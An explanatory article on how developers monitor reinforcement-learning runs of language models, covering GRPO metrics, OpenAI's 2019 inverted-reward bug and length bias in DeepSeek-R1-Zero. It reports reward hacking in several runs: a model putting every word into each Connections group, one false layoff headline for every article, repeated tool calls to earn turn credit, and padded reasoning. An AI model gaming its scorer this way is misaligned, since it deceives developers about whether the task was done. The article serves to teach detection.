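# How AI developers notice training problems: reward curves, aggregate metrics and reading transcripts

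## How a training run is watched, and a 2019 run that went wrong overnight

Developers monitor a language model during training to check that it is learning what they want it to learn. The training software plots averages, such as the model's score or the length of its answers, and saves some of the text the model writes so that people can read it.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into something people can use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists three post-training methods: imitating example answers, learning from human preferences, and practising tasks that a program can mark. Preference training often uses reinforcement learning, and practice on marked tasks always does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, receives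 scores for them and shifts towards whatever scored well. The model therefore trains on its own writing, which nobody has read in advance and which changes as the model changes, so a fault can appear halfway through a run that began well. These runs are long enough to make such a fault expensive. Lambert reports that the first reinforcement-learning run for the open model Olmo 3 took about five days, and its extension took 21 more on 224 GPUs.

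### One step of training

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, such as maths problems or the opening lines of a story. The current model writes several answers to each prompt. One complete attempt is a rollout (called an "episode" in older papers), and its written record, including any reasoning and calls to outside tools, is a transcript. A scorer gives each rollout a number, the reward. An optimiser then changes the model's weights slightly, making text like the high-scoring rollouts more probable and text like the low-scoring ones less probable. The updated model answers the next batch.

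A training run soon produces more text than anyone can read. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a maths run by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Each step used 512 prompts with 16 answers per prompt, and an answer could be up to 20,480 tokens long. A single point on a reward curve, which plots the average reward at each step, can therefore represent 8,192 answers.

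When a task has a checkable answer, the scorer is a verifier, a program that compares the model's final answer with the known one. Yu and colleagues gave 1 for a match and −1 for anything else. No program can check whether a story is cheerful, so for such tasks developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues did this at OpenAI with GPT-2, an early language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They showed paid labelers four continuations of a passage and asked them to pick the best. The reward model gave each continuation a score r and was trained to maximize e^r for the chosen continuation divided by the sum of e^r over all four. The team then rescaled the scores so that the starting model's text averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A reward of 2 therefore means that the text scored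 two standard deviations above the starting model's average.

The update needs one more quantity, because a raw reward gives no hint of whether an answer was good for its prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

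A_i is the advantage of rollout i. The update makes that rollout's tokens more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative. Von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide to GRPO dashboards, gives the example of a group of four answers with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

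Such groups become more common as a run succeeds. Yu and colleagues found that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept growing, leaving fewer useful prompts in each batch. The last of several changes they made was to discard the uniform groups and sample replacements, which raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

The formula also makes the reward curve a less direct measure of learning. Adding 5 to every reward raises the curve by 5 but leaves the advantages unchanged. A developer therefore cannot tell from the curve's height how much the model still has to learn from its prompts. With a fixed verifier, however, the mean reward is the pass rate on another scale, which is worth knowing, so von Csefalvay goes too far in concluding that reward alone gives a developer no information.

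### The dashboard

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training library, lists about twenty numbers that the software records during training. Most are aggregate metrics, single numbers that summarise many rollouts. A typical dashboard shows these:

- Mean reward. A rise means that the model is earning more from its scorer, either with better answers or by exploiting a weakness in the scoring.
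- Mean response length. Growth may come from fuller reasoning or from padding, and a sudden drop may mean that the model has found a short cut.
- KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. A steep climb can be the first sign of text that no longer reads like ordinary language.
- Entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. A collapse means that the model has stopped trying alternatives, and Yu and colleagues associate very high values with gibberish and repetition.
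- Held-out scores, from tests on tasks that play no part in the reward. If they stall while the reward climbs, the model is probably fitting its training tasks, or its scorer, too closely.

Practitioners interpret changes in response length differently, and a length curve is weak evidence until something else explains it. Von Csefalvay writes that a steady drift in length almost always indicates reward hacking, in which the model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. Yu and colleagues see growing length as room for more complex reasoning, accept long flat or falling stretches as normal, and judge length only together with validation accuracy. The original GRPO loss also contains a term that biases length by itself.

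Held-out scores are the main check on the reward curve. Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward in their experiments often had little correlation with accuracy on the validation set. But held-out scores are noisy too. When the Olmo 3 team reran the same tests, Lambert reports, the standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point fall is therefore well within the noise on GPQA but more than four standard deviations on MMLU. To spot a badly broken set-up, Lambert advises watching the tests that normally hardly move, because a serious fault can lower their scores by 10 to 20 points.

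Von Csefalvay calls the spread of rewards within groups the most important metric for GRPO, and tells readers to find it in the library's log under "reward_std". But the current manual defines "reward_std" as the spread over the whole batch. Suppose half the prompts are so easy that every answer earns 1, and the other half are so hard that every answer earns 0. The batch-wide spread is 0.5, which looks healthy, but every advantage is zero. The log has a separate entry for the share of samples in groups where every reward is the same, which would be 100% here.

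A training run may have no KL curve. Yu and colleagues dropped the KL term from their method because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The Hugging Face library leaves the term out by default and records the divergence only when a developer turns the term on. In 2019 OpenAI's researchers considered the term essential, and it was central to the best-known accident of that period.

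### OpenAI's inverted reward

Ziegler and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. The model saw an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. A standard run had two million such episodes.

A reward model is only a rough stand-in for human taste, and a language model under pressure to score well will find text that the reward model overrates. When the team trained against an automatic sentiment scorer with no restraint, one continuation contained the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a KL penalty:

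R = r − β·KL

For one continuation, the KL term is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model minus the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. Gibberish has a tiny probability under the starting model, so its KL term and penalty are large. The coefficient β controls how strongly the penalty discourages drift from the starting model. In the sentiment runs, the software continually adjusted β to hold the average KL term at 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At that distance, the trained model gives its own continuations, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times the probability that the starting model would give them. Spread over 24 tokens, that ratio is compatible with fluent prose.

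Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reconstructs OpenAI's code, calculates the penalty for a three-token response. After one update, the tokens' log-probabilities have changed by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64, a total of about 0.26. With β at 0.15, the starting value in the reconstruction, the penalty is about 0.04, so a score of 0.4 from the reward model becomes a reward of 0.36. The software computes this for every response but never displays most of the results, so a wrong sign is easy to miss. Sign errors also appear in the published formulas, where the Hugging Face post omits the minus sign from the penalty and the 2019 paper omits the one needed in the reward model's loss.

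During a tidy-up of the code, someone at OpenAI introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Had the bug negated the whole expression and done nothing else, the model would have trained on −r + β·KL. That pays for drifting as far as possible from natural language, and the result is nonsense. Anyone who glances at a sample of nonsense knows that the run is broken. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty inside the expression. The model therefore trained on

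−(r + β·KL) = −r − β·KL

and the two reversals cancelled for the KL term alone. The penalty on unnatural text worked as designed, while the preference score pointed backwards.

Three invented continuations, with β at 0.15, show what each version favours:

| Continuation | r | KL term | Intended: r − β·KL | Whole reward negated: −r + β·KL | The actual bug: −r − β·KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 6 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −2.9 |
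| Sexually explicit and fluent | −3 | 10 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 100 | −15 | 15 | −15 |

The explicit text ranks first in the last column because labelers were told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never to choose it, even when its tone was positive. The reward model therefore learned to give such text the lowest scores, which the inverted objective turned into the highest. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and report that the model quickly came to write only this kind of text, however innocent the opening.

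The authors were asleep while this happened, and they noticed only when training had finished.

It is unknown whether the curves would have warned the team had they been awake, because Ziegler and colleagues do not print the curves from the faulty run or report where in the calculation the sign went wrong. The KL curve would have looked normal. With the double reversal, β still rises when the model strays too far, which increases the penalty for straying. (Had the whole reward been negated and nothing else gone wrong, a rising β would have rewarded the model for straying further, and the KL curve would have shot upwards.) The reward curve would have depended on which quantity was plotted. The quantity that the optimiser was maximising would have climbed as in any successful run, whereas the reward model's own score would have sunk below zero. *lm human preference details*, the code behind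 Hugging Face's reconstruction, plots both.

### What the labelers saw, and when

The labelers, who worked through Scale AI, were the only people who might have read the model's output that night. Whether they did depends on which of the team's two methods of collecting labels the run used, and neither the paper nor OpenAI's blog post specifies this. In an offline run, labelers judged only text from the starting model, before reinforcement learning began, so they would have finished before the first explicit continuation existed.

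In an online run, by contrast, the software sent labelers fresh text from the current model throughout training, kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for them, and retrained the reward model 19 times on their answers. If labels fell behind schedule, training paused until more came in. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the usual delay between generating a sample and receiving its label as about 30 minutes. If the faulty run was online, labelers were reading its output all night, within an hour of its being generated, and the run could not have continued without their answers.

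But the labelers had no way to report the problem. The labeling system showed them a passage with four continuations and recorded only a digit from 0 to 3 for the best one. If all four were pornographic, a labeler could only pick the least bad. Each choice made the reward model slightly better at recognizing what people dislike, and because the sign was reversed, training pushed the language model to produce more of it.

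The paper's proposed remedy makes the online reading the likelier one, though it is still an inference. The paper proposes an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop the line, so that any labeler could halt a training run. This would have been useless to labelers who never saw the output. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (2024), a script for a popular video, depicts the labelers marking down explicit text in vain while the model grows worse, but it also says that OpenAI never revealed the exact details.

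An online run also produced a number that should have revealed the fault. At a constant rate, the software mixed two continuations from the starting model with two from the current one, and the labelers' choices showed how often the current model won. A model that wrote only explicit text would have lost to ordinary book prose almost every time. A simple automatic alarm on that win rate could have stopped the run as surely as a labeler with a cord. For detection, the plainest feature of the accident is that nobody on the team looked at any curve or text until morning, although it is often told as a lesson about bad objectives.

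### Seeing a number and seeing an output

A metric measures how much of a chosen quantity the model produced, but developers can read the outputs to see what the model did to produce it, including things that nobody thought to measure. The 2019 project had a second episode in which the metrics and the outputs gave different pictures of the model's behavior, this time while the team was awake.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. These results worried the researchers, because a small model should not beat people so easily. The summaries turned out to be mostly copies. The model lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Copying does keep a summary accurate, and when the researchers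 checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only statements that the source supported. But they disagreed with the labelers because, as OpenAI explains, they judged the human summaries to be accurate too, and better at capturing the overall message. Labelers in a hurry had apparently just chosen whichever summary copied.

Reading the summaries was not enough to prevent the fault, because the labelers had read or at least skimmed them, and their own habits caused it. Finding it took a reader who knew what the summaries were for and had a reason to look, which was a suspiciously good number. The team often graded outputs themselves during the project, although they were reluctant to publish the results. Even so, they frequently discovered only after a run was over that label quality had declined.

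Four years later, Hugging Face tried to repeat the summarisation experiment in a run of almost four days. The reward rose as it should, with no sign of a problem, but a few printed samples showed that the model had overfitted in some way that Hugging Face's post does not diagnose. The copying that OpenAI had described was hard to reproduce.

Current tools record both metrics and transcripts, but in very unequal amounts. *RL Training Outputs*, Thinking Machines' guide to its training service, describes a file with one line of metrics for every training iteration, and its first code example plots the mean reward from that file. The prompts and responses go into a different file, and by default the software logs them in full for only four groups of rollouts. In a run the size of Yu and colleagues', that would be four of the 512 prompts at each step, with only statistics kept for the other 508.

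## Sudden jumps in reward: two runs at OpenPipe

When a fault appears in every logged answer, reading a few is enough to expose it. In two training runs at OpenPipe, a start-up that trained small language models for specific tasks, a sudden rise in the reward curve prompted someone to read the answers. The company's founder, Kyle Corbitt, described both runs in a conference talk, *How to Train Your Agent* (2025).

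### A puzzle that seemed solved

Connections is a New York Times word puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four, each with a hidden link. It is hard for language models because it takes broad knowledge and some lateral thinking. An OpenPipe engineer was training a model to play it, and for about 40 steps the model made no progress. Then the reward climbed steeply, from near 0.3 to above 1.4 on the chart in Corbitt's slides. The engineer told the team that they had solved Connections.

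The team then looked at the answers and found that the model was putting all 16 words into every group. The verifier evidently checked that each group contained the right four words but didn't limit the group to four, so the answer earned a perfect score even though 12 of the words in each group were wrong.

The chart is labelled "val/reward", which normally means the score on held-out validation puzzles. Validation didn't reveal the problem here, presumably because the same verifier marked both the validation and training puzzles. Testing on new puzzles would show whether a model had memorised its training puzzles, but it can't reveal a mistake in the verifier.

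Even without the transcripts, a near-vertical climb to a perfect score was suspicious, as the labelers' strong preference for GPT-2's summaries had been in 2019. Brad Hilton, who built training tools at OpenPipe, had also tried Connections, and his *Reinforcement Learning Report* (2025) records several failures. Small reasoning models did poorly, and Hilton abandoned a run with a 14-billion-parameter model after eight steps. He thought this was because the puzzle depends on world knowledge, which small models have less of. If he was right, a few training steps could teach a model a better way of answering but could hardly supply the missing facts about words.

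### One title for every article

In Corbitt's other example, from his own project, he wanted a model to write titles that would do well on Hacker News, a site where readers vote on links and stories about technology. To score the titles, he first trained a reward model to predict votes. According to a summary of Corbitt's *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time*, he trained it on 114,000 past stories, including their titles, web addresses, dates and contents. Corbitt explained in the Hacker News discussion of that post (2024) that the reward model was a language model with a different final layer, which had a single output for the predicted score instead of one output for every possible next token.

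In the reinforcement-learning run, another model received stories without their titles and wrote new ones for the reward model to score. The reward rose gradually for about 1,000 steps. Corbitt was watching the curve and reading the titles, which looked good to him as someone who spent a lot of time on Hacker News. In a later podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, he recalled that the model had learned, among other things, that the site's readers dislike titles that capitalize every word.

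The reward jumped near step 1,200. Corbitt could see that the model had learned something but not what, so he looked at the titles again. The model was now ignoring the articles and giving every one the same false title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce".

Corbitt's details differ on the podcast, where he puts the jump after "maybe 100 steps or so" and the layoffs at 75% of the workforce. He had the plot on screen during the talk and was speaking from memory on the podcast, so step 1,200 is probably more accurate. Only the podcast gives the size of the jump in the average predicted score, from about 3 to about 180.

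Corbitt acknowledged that the reward model was probably right to predict many votes for news of that kind. But its input included the article as well as the title, and it still gave the mismatch a high score. This is probably because people who submit real stories seldom give them completely unrelated titles, so the 114,000 examples contained little evidence of how such submissions do.

Corbitt fixed the problem by adding a second judge. He gave another language model both the title and the article and asked whether the title contained anything that the article did not support. In the podcast he adds that any such title scored zero. Training then went smoothly. The judge ruled out all unsupported titles, whereas with a simpler ban on the one headline, the model could have switched to another sensational falsehood.

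### How a discovery becomes a step in the curve

Both curves changed abruptly, although each update changes the model only slightly. GRPO, which compares each rollout with others on the same prompt, offers a simple illustration of how that can happen, but Corbitt does not name the training method for either run. The Connections run probably used GRPO, because Hilton's first attempts at the puzzle did, and the company's open-source library, *Agent Reinforcement Trainer*, uses it too (Hilton, Corbitt and colleagues, 2025). The method for the Hacker News run, one of Corbitt's early tests of reinforcement learning, is unknown.

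Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a puzzle, and the verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. At first all eight fail, so the model learns nothing from the puzzle. Then one attempt happens to stuff extra words into the groups, and it passes. The mean reward is now 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The advantages are

passing attempt: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65

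each failing attempt: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

The same calculation for other numbers of passes gives:

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training therefore reinforces a passing attempt most strongly when passes are rarest. Every token in that attempt has the same advantage, but the update has little effect on tokens that the model was almost certain to write anyway. According to Corbitt, most of the credit goes to the unusual choices, on the assumption that something unusual caused the unusual score. Here the unusual choice is putting a fifth word in a group, and the update makes the model more likely to do the same on the next puzzle.

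That one lucky attempt hardly moves the average. The curve becomes steep because each group that contains the trick makes it more probable, so more of the later groups contain it too. The all-words answer passes on every puzzle, whereas a correct solution works on only one, so every group that contains the all-words answer reinforces the same behavior.

A toy model shows how lopsided the growth is. Treat the trick as a single choice that the model makes with probability p, let it always pass while everything else fails, and assume large groups. The average push on the log-odds of the trick is then proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Converting log-odds back into a probability multiplies this by p(1 − p), so each update raises p by an amount proportional to

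(p(1 − p))^1.5

This is about 0.001 when p is 1%, 0.125 when p is 50%, and 0.001 again when p is 99%. The trick spreads about 127 times as fast at 50% as at 1%, so a plot of average reward shows a long flat stretch, then a steep rise, then a plateau.

Other methods can also produce a sudden jump in reward. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO is based on, trains a separate model to predict the score and reinforces whatever scores higher than predicted. A newly discovered trick scores much higher than predicted, so PPO reinforces it strongly.

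GRPO would produce much the same advantages from the Hacker News scores, even though they were not zeros and ones. Suppose one layoff title has a predicted score of 180 and seven ordinary titles have scores of 3. The advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, because the formula subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If the ordinary titles instead vary from 2 to 4, the best of them gets about −0.36 and the worst about −0.40. With one such outlier in the group, the model would learn almost nothing about which ordinary title was better, which is the kind of thing it had been learning in the first 1,000 steps.

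Once every attempt in a group uses the trick and gets the same score, the reward doesn't push the model to stop using it. According to a chapter on GRPO published by Manning, an average reward of 1.0 indicates that all the sampled answers are correct and that further training is usually pointless. With a faulty verifier, the same plateau shows only that the verifier accepts all the answers.

The toy model also suggests why Corbitt's reading turned up nothing bad before the jump. If 1% of the titles had been about Google layoffs, a person who read 20 of them would have had an 18% chance of seeing any. After the jump, comparing any two titles would have been enough to spot the problem. Corbitt concludes that a model that finds a trick will use it as often as it can, so a random sample of outputs taken after 50 or 100 steps will probably contain it. That is sound for tricks that work on nearly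 every prompt, as both of these did. It is much less reassuring about a loophole that only a few prompts allow, which would barely change the average reward and would be rare in any small sample.

Corbitt's runs were also cheap to repeat, at a few dozen to a few hundred dollars each. He suspects the largest developers can detect their models' hacks almost as easily, but that a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars may be too expensive to repeat.

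### A steep rise in the email agent

In the same talk, Corbitt showed a curve with a steep rise that did not signal a problem. It came from ART·E, an agent that answers questions about an email inbox by searching for keywords and opening messages. OpenPipe started from Qwen 2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, and trained it on emails that became public after the energy company Enron collapsed. Its accuracy on validation questions rose from about 40% to 96%. OpenAI's o3, the best model that OpenPipe had tested without training, reached 90%.

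Most of the early gain came in what Corbitt calls a "very sharp bump", followed by a slower climb. He tentatively suggests that the model was learning to call its tools properly. That would fit the mechanism behind the two exploits, since a correctly written search helps with nearly every question, just as the all-words answer passed on every puzzle. Reinforcement learning quickly spreads a behavior that raises reward across many problems, whether or not the developers would approve of it. A jump is therefore a good reason to read the transcripts, but its steepness is not evidence of whether the model has learned the task or found a loophole.

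The timing of a jump is slightly more informative. ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025), a summary of OpenPipe's write-up, confirms that this run used GRPO, with 12 questions per batch and four attempts at each. If each question had started with a 40% chance of success, about 84% of the groups would have contained both right and wrong answers, giving the model plenty to learn from at the first step. Some questions were easier than others, so the true share was lower, but one would still expect an early rise. A jump after a long plateau, as in the Connections run, suggests instead that the model has started doing something it almost never did before, though this could still be a real skill.

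The case for trusting ART·E's rise depends on how OpenPipe scored and monitored the run. Another language model compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the emails. One stock reply is less likely to score well this way than with a model that predicts votes. The test questions came from eight inboxes that were not used in training. OpenPipe also recorded 15 metrics, including malformed outputs and bad tool calls. If Corbitt is right about the bump, those two should have fallen as accuracy rose, which any developer with such a log can quickly check. The team also regularly read the model's outputs, because good averages alone could not rule out a hack.

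An early experiment in the same project had given them reason to be cautious. OpenPipe gave the model partial credit for taking more turns, hoping that it would explore the inbox more thoroughly. Instead, the model learned to repeat its last tool call until it reached the turn limit. A chart would have shown the number of turns rising, but the number also rose in the successful run, where the average went above six before the model learned to search efficiently. Somebody had to read the tool calls to tell whether the model was searching thoroughly or repeating itself.

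## Answers that grow longer: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the GRPO length term

At OpenPipe, people read the answers because a curve had jumped suddenly. A curve that climbs slowly over thousands of steps is easier to ignore, especially if developers welcome the climb. Many developers welcomed rising response length in 2025 because DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the year's most admired models, had become better at mathematics as its answers grew longer.

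### R1-Zero's lengthening answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. They took a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of imitating example answers, and ran GRPO for 10,400 steps on problems with checkable answers. Each step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. The reward depended only on the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response, so it did not directly reward length.

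During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average length of its answers to training questions also rose steadily, into the thousands of tokens. Guo and colleagues called this an increase in "thinking time". They said it fostered more sophisticated reasoning and described it as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

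Part of the rise in answer length had an external cause. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues report that length and performance both jumped as a result. Many answers had presumably been reaching the old limit.

Throughout training, the team also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", chosen by three experts. The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

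But longer answers contain more of almost every word. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave the same 500 maths questions to R1-Zero and to the model it started from. The average right answer had grown from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold. If DeepSeek counted total occurrences on answers that grew by a similar factor, reflective words did not become more common relative to the rest of the text. The late surge in "wait" is better evidence of a change in style, although it happened around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

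Liu and colleagues also checked whether reflection went with better answers. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, since a model may reflect most when an attempt is already going wrong, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reflection may have helped R1-Zero explore during training.

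### How GRPO goes easy on long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues proposed that some of the growth in runs like this comes from the arithmetic of the update. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, but GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the answers, so the weight on each token is

A_i / |o_i|

where |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i. Take a wrong answer with an advantage of −1. If it is 500 tokens long, the penalty per token is 1/500, or 0.002. If it is 5,000 tokens long, the penalty per token is only 0.0002. Among wrong answers, the update therefore discourages the tokens of long ones least. Among right answers it reinforces the tokens of short ones most.

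Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by the same constant for every answer, such as the maximum permitted length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never solves. Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the constant is 10,000. The weights per token are then:

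| Answer | Length in tokens | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | +0.002 | +0.00005 |
| Right | 5,000 | +0.0002 | +0.00005 |
| Wrong | 500 | −0.002 | −0.00005 |
| Wrong | 5,000 | −0.0002 | −0.00005 |

Length no longer affects the weight. The numbers in the last column are smaller, but this is harmless because a developer can make up for it with a higher learning rate.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using competition maths questions and a reward of 1 or 0. Under both methods, answers grew longer as reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO and reasoned about as well. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO lengthens answers in general, especially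 wrong ones.

Dr. GRPO removes two divisions, so this comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from the length term. ByteDance's *DAPO* recipe is a cleaner test because it keeps the division by the standard deviation and changes only how tokens are weighted, counting each equally regardless of answer length. Yu and colleagues made the change after noticing that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, which the original formula barely penalised. It raised their AIME score only from 41 to 42, but they found that length then grew in a healthier way.

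Other researchers disagree about how much the term matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports Liu and colleagues. It found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. The weights of +0.002 and −0.002 on the two short answers in the table do cancel, but the weights in a real batch may not, because right and wrong answers usually differ in length.

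It is also uncertain whether the length term affected R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues took the term from the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a unit and does not divide by length, and the code used to train R1-Zero may have followed either version.

Liu and colleagues also found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. But PPO usually applies a KL penalty to every token, and Guo and colleagues point out that these penalties add up over a long answer, which may keep answers short. Two developers who train the same model on the same questions could therefore get different length curves just because they used different software.

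### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The length term affects right and wrong answers differently, so a developer can look for its influence by plotting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. *R²PO* (2026) compares them on 100 grade-school maths problems. Between step 100 of a GRPO run and a later stage, the average right answer stayed at 212 tokens while the average wrong one grew from 281 to 295. Liu and colleagues would expect this pattern, but the increase is only 5% and comes from a small sample.

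R1-Zero doesn't show that pattern. Its wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as its right ones before training and 1.65 times as long afterwards. Both kinds grew by about the same proportion, which is some evidence against the length term as the main cause. It isn't conclusive, because a model often can't predict whether its answer will be right, and training that encourages longer wrong answers can make right ones longer too.

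Question difficulty also complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer because they come more often from hard questions, which need more work. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) partly controls for this by grouping questions by difficulty. On hard questions, the shortest quarter of a GRPO-trained model's answers averaged 12,719 tokens and were right 83% of the time, while the longest quarter averaged 23,834 tokens and were right 60% of the time. Difficulty, at least when measured this coarsely, therefore doesn't fully explain why wrong answers are longer. A developer can control for difficulty more finely, without collecting new data, by comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers within each GRPO group.

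Separate curves for right and wrong answers also show when the average length has changed only because the mix of answers has. Suppose right answers average 1,000 tokens and wrong ones 3,000. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the overall mean rises from 1,400 to 1,800, though neither kind of answer has grown longer. In R1-Zero the mix shifted the other way, because training turned most of the wrong answers into right ones. Right answers tend to be shorter, so the overall average understated how much each kind had grown.

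### Answers that never finish

Some answers are long because the model doesn't finish before the software cuts it off at the length limit. A few of these can raise the mean length considerably. If 90% of answers finish at 2,000 tokens and 10% run to a limit of 20,000, the mean is 3,800. Hugging Face's training library records both the mean length of all answers and the mean length of those that finished. Von Csefalvay takes a large gap between the two as a sign that the limit is too low for the task, and also suggests comparing the rewards of truncated and finished answers.

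Truncated answers can distort a comparison between the lengths of right and wrong answers, because they are usually scored as wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), where the limit was 8,192 tokens, the share of responses that were truncated and the share with no valid answer correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 in every run. If wrong answers get longer during training, it may therefore be because more answers are hitting the limit. Whether a truncated answer counts as wrong depends on the scorer. *GlyphBench* (2026) counts one as right if the correct answer can be found in it.

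Truncation also affects what the model learns. When Yu and colleagues left truncated answers out of the update, their model's AIME score rose from 30 to 36. They believe the usual penalty for truncation had been punishing sound reasoning only for its length. The same penalty can shorten answers over a run while reasoning improves. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), the mean reward on code-reasoning tasks rose from 0.6 to 1.8 while answers became shorter and the share over the limit fell to 5%.

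Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, documented a much more abrupt failure. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes the answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. The score for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

so the student earns most for tokens that the teacher considers much likelier than the student does. The researchers trained three student–teacher pairs on a set of 13,000 maths problems. Besides accuracy, they tracked the share of answers that hit the length limit and the share that ended in heavy repetition. To detect repetition, they ran the last 10,000 characters of an answer through an ordinary file compressor. Repeated text compresses very well, so they flagged any ending that shrank more than tenfold.

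At first, accuracy improved in all three runs and hardly any answers repeated themselves, although about a quarter to a half of the training answers, depending on the student, already hit the length limit. Within about 30 steps, nearly all the training answers were hitting it. The repetition rate rose from almost zero to between 30% and 60%, and accuracy on validation problems collapsed.

The average training score rose sharply at the same moment. Once a passage had repeated itself a few times, the next word was easy to predict, and the teacher's probability for it rose more than the student's. After the collapse, repetitive tokens made up about 30% of the text and their scores averaged four to nine times those of other tokens, so each update encouraged more repetition. A developer who watched only the training score would have thought the run was improving.

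Luo and colleagues consider this failure distinct from GRPO's length bias, because repetitive tokens themselves earn higher scores. But their loss kept GRPO's division by length, which may have contributed. In their tests, mixing complete, good solutions into the training data and penalising drift from the starting model prevented the sudden collapse.

### Reading the long answers

A developer who plots separate curves for right, wrong and truncated answers can tell apart a change in accuracy, growth in only the wrong answers, and a rise in unfinished answers. Someone has to read the answers to find out whether the longer right ones contain more reasoning or just more padding, and what the model was doing when it hit the length limit.

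Some tasks have no simple right or wrong by which to split the answers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), language models graded answers to legal and financial questions during training. The average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens for law and 2,400 for finance to about 4,900, whichever model did the grading. The paper includes no dedicated test for reward hacking, and the length figures alone don't show whether the extra text was useful.

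Some padding is obvious to anyone who opens a transcript. *Chart-RVR* (2025) rewarded a model for longer reasoning about charts, and the model sometimes padded its reasoning with blank lines or repeated characters. The training method now raises the length reward in stages.

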